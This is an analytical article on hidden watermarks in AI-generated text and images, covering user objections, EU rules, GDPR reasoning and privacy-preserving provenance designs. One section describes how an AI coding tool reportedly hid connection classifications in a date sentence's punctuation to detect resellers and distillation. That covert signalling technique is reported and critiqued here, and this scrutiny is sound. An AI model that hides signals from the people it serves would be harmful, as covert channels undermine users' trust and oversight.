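The blogger John Gruber, whom Carpenter quotes, expects a tool to choose the best words it can and "not corrupt its output for the sake of watermarking". This objection would apply even if nobody ever ran a detector.

When Claude rates "grey" and "overcast" equally, it picks between them by chance even without a watermark, so a watermark that influences the pick doesn't replace a better word. The objection that watermarks worsen word choice assumes that an unmarked model always writes the best available word.

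Carpenter finds it hard to see how favoring one word over another can leave quality unchanged, and is especially concerned about research papers, where exact wording matters. The watermarking key has little influence where only one word is right. But when the model gives two words similar probabilities and an expert would prefer one of them, the watermark could select the worse word, though so could chance. Google compared Gemini users' ratings and found no overall loss of quality, but an average over everyday conversations doesn't show whether specialists would notice a difference in their own field.

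Masnick thinks the objection is stronger when Claude edits a person's prose, because it may nudge the writer towards particular synonyms. But Masnick sees this as a reason to use the tool differently, since writers can reject its suggestions.

### Objections to having no choice

One X user quoted by Gizmodo asked why they, "being a non EU citizen", should have a paid subscription that watermarks their work. Anthropic said it had no durable way to limit the mark by region. Masnick finds this hard to believe, because websites commonly restrict features by country. OpenAI's plan in October to mark ChatGPT text only for eligible users in the EU supports Masnick's doubt. However, a user in Paris can use a VPN to appear to be in New York, and Anthropic may have wanted a method that did not depend on location checks.

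Masnick also notes that the Code does not require marks on text that a model has only corrected or translated, so Anthropic went further than it had to by marking it. Masnick partly defends this choice, saying the company would otherwise need to tell editing apart from writing in every request.

This objection, unlike the worry about identification, is about consent, so better privacy would not remove it. Claude's users cannot turn the mark off, so anyone who disliked it had to accept it or leave. Switching to Gemini would not necessarily have helped, because Google had been watermarking text there since 2024. Masnick observes that people were angry with Anthropic even though Google appeared to be doing much the same. Anthropic's detailed explanation made it an easier target, which gives other companies a reason to explain less.

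### Did Claude Code contain "personalized tracking"?

The Scholarly Kitchen argues that the text watermark deserves suspicion and states that Anthropic had been caught embedding "personalized tracking in its code generation tools". The tool was Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software. A developer called Thereallo examined version 2.1.196 and published its decoded instructions on 30 June 2026 in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*.

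Along with each task, Claude Code sends Anthropic's model some background information, including a sentence that gives the date. Thereallo found that the program could alter the punctuation of this sentence to report the answers to three questions:

| Question | Change if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Is the computer's time zone Shanghai or Urumqi? | Slashes replace the hyphens in the date |
| Is the connection address on a concealed list of domains? | A different apostrophe in "Today's" |
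| Does the address contain a keyword for a Chinese AI lab, such as "deepseek"? | A different apostrophe again, with a fourth kind if both address checks are positive |

The list covered Chinese companies and services that resell access to Claude. It also included "cn", which would match any address ending in .cn. The program made these checks only if the user had set it to connect through an address other than Anthropic's. Anyone using Anthropic's address sent the normal punctuation, whatever their time zone.

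Three yes-or-no answers amount to three bits, enough for eight combinations, while numbering a million accounts takes twenty bits. The marker held no name, account number or device number, and everyone in the same time zone who used the same reseller would have sent the same one. Because it could only place a person in a group, calling it "personalized" is wrong.

The code that Thereallo published also adds the user's email address to the same background information. When an address was available, Anthropic could have connected the marker to a person by reading the rest of the request. Requests through a reseller might have led only to the reseller's account.

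The marker was also in the prompt sent to Anthropic, not in the software that Claude wrote, so someone who later found that software online could not have read the marker from it. The marker therefore does not show that Claude's output carried a hidden identifier in July or August.

Agentpedia reports that a second researcher, Adnane Khan, found the same behaviour in three versions of the program. Anthropic did not dispute it. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) reports that Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, confirmed on X that the company had added the code in March as an "experiment". It was meant to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on Claude's answers. He said the company had since introduced stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the code. Anthropic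 then removed it, but Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) noted on 7 July that the company had not published a detailed account of the feature.

The names for this marker varied as much as those for Paint's. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) called the code "spyware-like". The Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code, citing "back-door risks" in a memo that Belanger quotes. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and nothing in the published code let anyone in. *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*, by the security company Penligent, accurately describes the code as logic that classified the connection and hid the result in a sentence. "Hidden tracker" is a more accurate name than "backdoor", since the program covertly reported where some requests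 were going.

Thereallo did not call the feature malicious and thought Anthropic had a legitimate reason to look for resellers, but objected to the secrecy. Thereallo argued that Anthropic could have sent the same information in a documented field, and that hiding it "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". However, a reseller could delete a documented field before forwarding the request, whereas it might overlook an apostrophe. Thereallo's point about trust still applies to the text watermark. Six weeks later, Anthropic asked people to believe that a hidden mark held nothing about them. They could not inspect the watermark's keys, and they had recently learned of another signal the company had hidden.

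### The case for separate names

Using the same name for different marks can mislead people. In Paint's settings, Microsoft uses "watermark" for the visible logo, so someone who turns the logo off could reasonably conclude that the picture has no watermark. Calling the settings "AI logo" and "hidden image number", and showing the second as always on, would prevent the mistake without explaining how watermarks work.

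Separate names would also help companies whose marks reveal less. Anthropic calls its text mark an "imperceptible watermark", a phrase that would fit Paint's hidden number equally well. If Anthropic called it an origin mark, people who knew the term could tell that it was not meant to distinguish one user from another. UNU's *Provenance, Not Proof* argues that news coverage made Claude's marks sound broader than they are, and separates the text watermark from the signed records that Anthropic attaches to files.

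The August reactions cannot show how much the name matters, because people learned about the word, the method and the worldwide rollout at the same time. An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could describe a shared "made by AI" signal to half the participants and a numbered mark to the other half. Within each half, they could call it a "watermark" for some participants and a "Content Credential" for others. They could then ask everyone whether a stranger could trace the picture to a person, and whether the company could. If the answers depended more on the name than on the description, the name would be misleading people.

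### When a reassuring name hides something

Companies usually name their own marks, and they tend to name them after the purpose they want people to think about. The term for the hidden number in Paint's Content Credentials is "soft binding", which is probably accurate but doesn't indicate that the same number could lead to a prompt and an account. Similarly, the term "experiment" for Claude Code's marker described why the company was trying it but not what it reported.

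The name "Content Credentials" sounds reassuring, but a valid credential can accompany a staged photograph or include the photographer's name. Alarming names also cause problems. If reporters call every hidden mark a tracker, readers have no separate word for marks that can be used to trace a person, and a company's public image doesn't benefit from choosing a design that can't.

A mark's name can also become out of date while the mark stays the same. If Microsoft changed how long it kept the records linked to its numbers, Paint's pictures would become easier or harder to trace, but they would look the same and the settings menu could keep its wording. Even carefully chosen terms would describe only what is in the file, not what is in the company's database.

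A short description next to the name could cover both. For Paint, it might read: "This picture contains a hidden number that is different for every request. You cannot turn it off. Microsoft keeps a record connecting the number to your account for ___ days." The first two sentences come from Li's analysis. Only Microsoft can fill in the number of days, which may be zero.

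## Should rules govern purpose or capability?

A rule on hidden marks could limit what a provider uses a mark for, or it could limit what the mark and its records make possible. The choice hardly matters for a shared "made by AI" signal, which can do little except identify AI content. It matters when each picture carries its own number, because a provider may add the number only to recover lost provenance records yet still be able to use it to find the customer. A purpose rule would allow the number as long as the provider used it only for recovery, while a capability rule would restrict the number, or the records behind it, because the provider could use them to find the customer.

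### The argument from purpose

The argument for judging marks by purpose has three premises:

1. Different aims need different information.
2. Collecting more than an aim needs creates risks that a company could avoid.
3. Users cannot consent to an aim that nobody has told them about.

If these are true, a company should state what each mark is for, include only the information needed for that purpose, and tell its users. WITNESS (2026) argued along these lines in its comments on the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice. The draft made it optional to record a file's full history, apparently in part to protect privacy. WITNESS thought this trade-off was unnecessary and proposed requiring "system provenance", such as the tools used and the order of the edits, while leaving out data traceable to a person or an original file unless someone chose to include it.

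Different aims often need different information. One bit is enough to show whether AI made a picture, and ten more can show which of 1,000 tools made it, without helping anyone find the customer. But a number that someone can use to look up one picture's record can also help them find the request that produced it, so it does not fit neatly into either of WITNESS's categories.

The premise about risk is also sound, since nobody can steal or demand data that does not exist. What an aim "needs" is less clear, because a company that gives its aim as "provenance and safety" could justify collecting almost anything. Payload length is a poor guide too, because a random 128-bit number with no lookup record reveals less about a customer than a 20-bit account number.

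A rule meant to protect provenance can also preserve personal information. Under the Code, companies should leave existing metadata intact when their AI systems process a file. WITNESS warned that under the draft, a company that deleted someone's name to protect that person would technically break this rule, and asked for an exception limited to personal information. The final Code allows some legitimate changes but does not include that exception.

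Paint's users could not consent to a hidden number they did not know about. But disclosure alone would not have given them a choice. Claude's users, for example, know about its watermark but cannot turn it off. A customer also cannot consent on behalf of a friend whose face is in the picture. And EU law does not always require consent, since a company may sometimes process personal data to meet a legal duty.

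### The argument from capability

A company's purpose may change under a new policy or new owners, while the pictures it has already marked stay the same. A court can also order the company to search its records, whatever its reason for keeping them. Carpenter made this point about text watermarks in The Scholarly Kitchen, and the Stokes case showed that Microsoft hands over device records under a court order. On this view, the law should depend on what the number and the records can reveal, rather than why the company created them.

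One identifier can easily serve two purposes. The second draft of the EU Code, as reproduced by WITNESS, called for "an interoperable identifier" in the metadata that a watermark or content fingerprint could refer to. It was meant to connect different kinds of mark, not to find users. But companies that gave each picture a different identifier could also have used it to look up the request that produced the picture. The final Code dropped the identifier.

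Function creep can happen without bad intentions. Under the final Code, if a company closes and nobody takes over its detector, it must give the detector to the authorities that supervise AI products, so that they can still recognise its old content. Bontcheva and colleagues attach confidentiality and security safeguards to this transfer. If the company used one origin mark for everyone, the authorities would receive a test for AI content, but if it put an account number in every picture, they might receive a tool for sorting pictures by user, whatever the company had intended the number for.

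Tracing people through AI watermarks is possible but not necessarily likely. Carpenter offers no example of a court doing it, and most companies have commercial reasons to protect their customers. But hidden marks in AI content are new, so the lack of cases is weak evidence about the next ten years. A picture may circulate for longer than that, and its maker cannot remove the number from other people's copies.

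### Where a capability rule has to stop

A company could turn nearly any marking scheme into a tracking scheme. Anthropic could give each account its own key. A company that uses only a visible logo could move it by a pixel or two for each customer. A company that adds no mark could keep a copy of everything it generates and search for matches. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) lists this approach among the main ways to detect AI content. A rule that banned every mark adaptable for tracking would treat Claude's apparently shared mark and Paint's numbers alike, so companies would have no reason to choose the safer design.

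One workable limit is to consider only content already in circulation. If Anthropic gave every account its own key tomorrow, nobody could use the new keys to trace text Claude wrote yesterday. But if a provider has kept its table of request numbers and promised not to use it, it can trace yesterday's pictures as soon as it breaks that promise. The same is true if the pictures carry an encrypted account number, even without a table. A rule could therefore assess the keys and records that exist today, and require a new assessment if the provider changes its design.

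A rule also has to specify how much effort to identify someone counts. The California Legislature's 2025 text defined provenance data by purpose, as data added to verify a file's authenticity, origin or history, but used a capability test to decide which of it was personal: whether someone could reasonably associate it with a user. EU law also has a reasonableness limit. Mondaq's *The Art of Staying Anonymous* explains that the EU test covers all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. This excludes far-fetched methods, but the answer can change as searching gets cheaper, so a number that is safe today may identify someone in five years.

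### How data protection law combines the two

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains several principles based on purpose. Under purpose limitation, a company may collect personal data only for specified, explicit purposes and may not use it in ways incompatible with them. Under data minimisation, it may collect only what those purposes require. The company must also delete or anonymise the data once it no longer needs to identify anyone.

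These principles apply only to personal data, and what counts as personal depends partly on capability. The information has to relate to an identifiable person. In a 2025 judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union repeated that information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. A random request number has no content about anyone, but if a provider uses it to look up a customer, it relates to that customer through its purpose.

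The case concerned pseudonymous data, in which a code replaces a person's name. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names. Stalla-Bourdillon writes in *Between nuance and caution* that the codes were for auditing, so that the agency could prove it had considered every comment. But the agency could also use them to find out who had written each comment.

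The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argued that coded data remains personal as long as the information needed to decode it exists. The Court rejected this argument, which is close to a capability rule with no limit. The comments were still personal data for the agency, which could decode them. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if it could neither undo the coding nor identify people in other ways, such as by cross-checking. The Court applied a regulation for EU institutions that defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR.

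The agency still had to tell people that it would share their comments. The Court of Justice of the European Union explains in *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) that this duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and depends on whether that organisation can identify the person. A provider that can identify its customers therefore could not avoid the duty by sending their request numbers to a company that can't identify them.

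### One request number, three sets of records

The judgment did not concern watermarks, but its reasoning suggests how EU law would treat the number in the harbour picture.

| Lookup record | Is the number personal data for the provider? | Is it personal data for others? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider keeps it | Yes | Probably not for a stranger with no realistic way to identify the customer |
| The provider has deleted it | Perhaps not, if nothing else leads to the customer | Probably not, on the same condition |
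| Another company holds it | Depends on whether the provider could realistically obtain it | Yes for that company, if it can identify the customer |

If the provider tells users that a watermark's number is only for recovering provenance, purpose limitation would make it hard to justify using the number to study individual customers' habits. Data minimisation would also limit what the provider stores. Recovery requires a table that connects numbers to provenance records, but the table does not need to contain accounts. The provider should leave accounts out if recovery is the only purpose, though it may be able to justify including them for a limited time if it also wants to investigate abuse. Purpose limitation would not stop a court from lawfully ordering the provider to disclose what it has in either case.

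Deleting the table makes the number anonymous only if nothing else can link it to the customer. The provider may still have a backup of the table, or a prompt log that it can match to the time in the picture's credentials. If the number is an encrypted account number, the provider also has to destroy the key.

If an independent company stores the table linking watermark numbers to customers and releases names only under a court order, the provider could argue that it has no realistic way to identify a customer from a number. That argument fails if the provider's contract lets it request names whenever it likes. If the independent company stores only numbers and provenance records, it may hold no personal data, unless it can identify someone in another way, such as from a face in a thumbnail.

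WITNESS argued that the GDPR was not enough on its own, because people dispute what counts as personal data in signed metadata. It also expected other countries to copy the Code, including countries with no equivalent of the GDPR. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) notes that the Code requires that logging protect privacy but does not explain in detail how.

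### What each safeguard prevents

Some safeguards remove information, while others control who may use it. Removing information protects users even if a company changes its policy or receives a court order, but it also prevents good uses of that information.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves possible | Cost for provenance recovery | Cost for abuse investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
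| No individual payload | Linking or tracing people through the mark | Searching stored prompts or pictures | The mark recovers only facts that many pictures share | The mark leads to the provider but not the account |
| Short retention | Lookups after the deadline | Lookups before it | None, if the provider deletes only the link to the account | Late reports lead nowhere |
| Separate custody | One company or thief identifying users alone | Identification if both companies cooperate or a court orders it | Higher running costs, and a risk that one company closes | Slower searches |
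| Disclosure to users | Secret purposes | Every kind of lookup | Little | Offenders also learn about the mark |
| Legal threshold for lookup | Casual searches and informal requests | Theft, and searches that meet the threshold | None, if it applies only to names | Delays, and some refused requests |
| Outside audits | Long-running violations that nobody notices | Violations between audits | Money and staff time | Money, and another group with access to sensitive records |

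Short retention limits both what a leak can expose and what investigators can find. If a service receives 10 million requests a day, someone who stole a 30-day table would get 300 million entries, while a one-year table would give them 3.65 billion. But if the police found an illegal picture three months after someone made it, the 30-day table would no longer contain its entry.

A legal threshold is more durable in law than in company policy. Xerox, for example, had reportedly relaxed its own court-order rule for some agencies by 1999. But a law protects users only as well as the courts that apply it, and a provider may have to obey courts in several countries.

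The EU Code requires companies to test whether their marks and detectors meet its requirements, and allows them to involve independent experts. Authorities can ask to see the documentation and to use the marking and detection systems. But an auditor could confirm that a watermark survives cropping without checking whether the provider stores the watermark's number next to an account. To verify a privacy promise, the auditor would also need to inspect databases, backups and access logs. WITNESS asked for public summaries of compliance and test results, but the final Code does not require them.

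### Recovering provenance without naming users

Suppose a provider wants people to be able to recover a picture's provenance from a screenshot, but does not want to be able to identify the customer. Its options depend on how much of the provenance it wants them to recover.

If the basic facts are enough, a service could put them directly in the watermark. Ten bits could identify one of 1,024 tools, eight bits the version, sixteen bits the date and four bits the type of edit. This 38-bit message would not need a repository. Every picture with the same details would carry the same message. At a service that makes 10 million pictures a day, millions of pictures might share one message. A service that makes only 500 a day could record the month instead of the date, so each message would cover more pictures. Outsiders could test this design by making pictures from two accounts on the same day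 and checking that the full messages matched.

To recover the full record, including a thumbnail and the editing history, the provider needs a stored copy and a way to find it. It could find the copy using a content fingerprint or, more reliably, a random number in the picture. Either way, the provider would have to keep account details out of the record and prevent anyone from matching the record to a prompt log. It could record the date instead of the exact time and quickly delete the link between prompts and accounts, but users would have to trust that it had done so.

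If the user's own computer generates the picture, cryptography can reduce that trust. The computer could choose the random number itself, but the provider would still see the number if it had to sign the record. A "blind signature" lets the provider sign something without seeing it. Here is a toy version, in which the provider publishes the numbers 55 and 3 and keeps 27 secret:

1. The computer wants a signature on the number 9. It picks a random number, 2, to disguise it.
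2. It calculates 9 × 2³ = 72, divides by 55, and sends the provider the remainder, 17.
3. The provider raises 17 to the power of 27, divides by 55, and returns the remainder, 8.
4. The computer divides 8 by its random number, 2, and gets the signature, 4.
5. Anyone can check that 4³ = 64 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 55.

The provider has seen 17 but not 9 or 4. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and could sign a hash of the whole provenance record this way. The computer would then send the record to another company's repository through a service that hides the computer's internet address.

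With this protection, the provider cannot check what it signs, so someone who tampered with the software could get a valid signature on a false record, such as one describing a genuine photograph as AI-generated. The method is also of little use if the provider generates the picture on its own servers, where it can keep a copy or a fingerprint linked to the user's account.

| Design | What a screenshot can recover | Can the provider name the customer? | What users must trust |
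|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and date in the watermark | A few basic facts | Not from the watermark, if enough pictures share the message | That the message holds nothing else, which outsiders can test |
| Content fingerprint and stored record | The full record, or sometimes a near-duplicate's | Yes, if it can match the record to an account | That the provider has deleted the connection |
| Random number and stored record | The full record | Yes, until it deletes every connection to the account | That it has deleted them all, including backups |
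| Blind signature on a locally made picture | The full record | Not from the signature or number alone | The software on the computer, and the separation between the companies |

If the tool and date are enough, the watermark with those facts is the best choice because it requires the least trust. For full records, the blind signature comes closest to the provider's aim, but only for pictures made on the user's own computer. For pictures made on its servers, the provider has to rely on deletion and audits. It could keep a separate 30-day log of prompts and accounts to investigate abuse, but if it could match the log to pictures, it could name the customers who made them in the last 30 days.

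The provider also has to protect the people who check pictures for a watermark. EFF points out that if a company keeps its detector secret, people may have to send the company private material to check it. A journalist who submitted a leaked picture would reveal the picture and their interest in it. The EU Code encourages companies to let people submit a derivative that does not reveal what the content shows. Publishing the detector would let the journalist run it privately, but EFF also notes that someone trying to remove the watermark could then keep editing the picture until the detector no longer found it.
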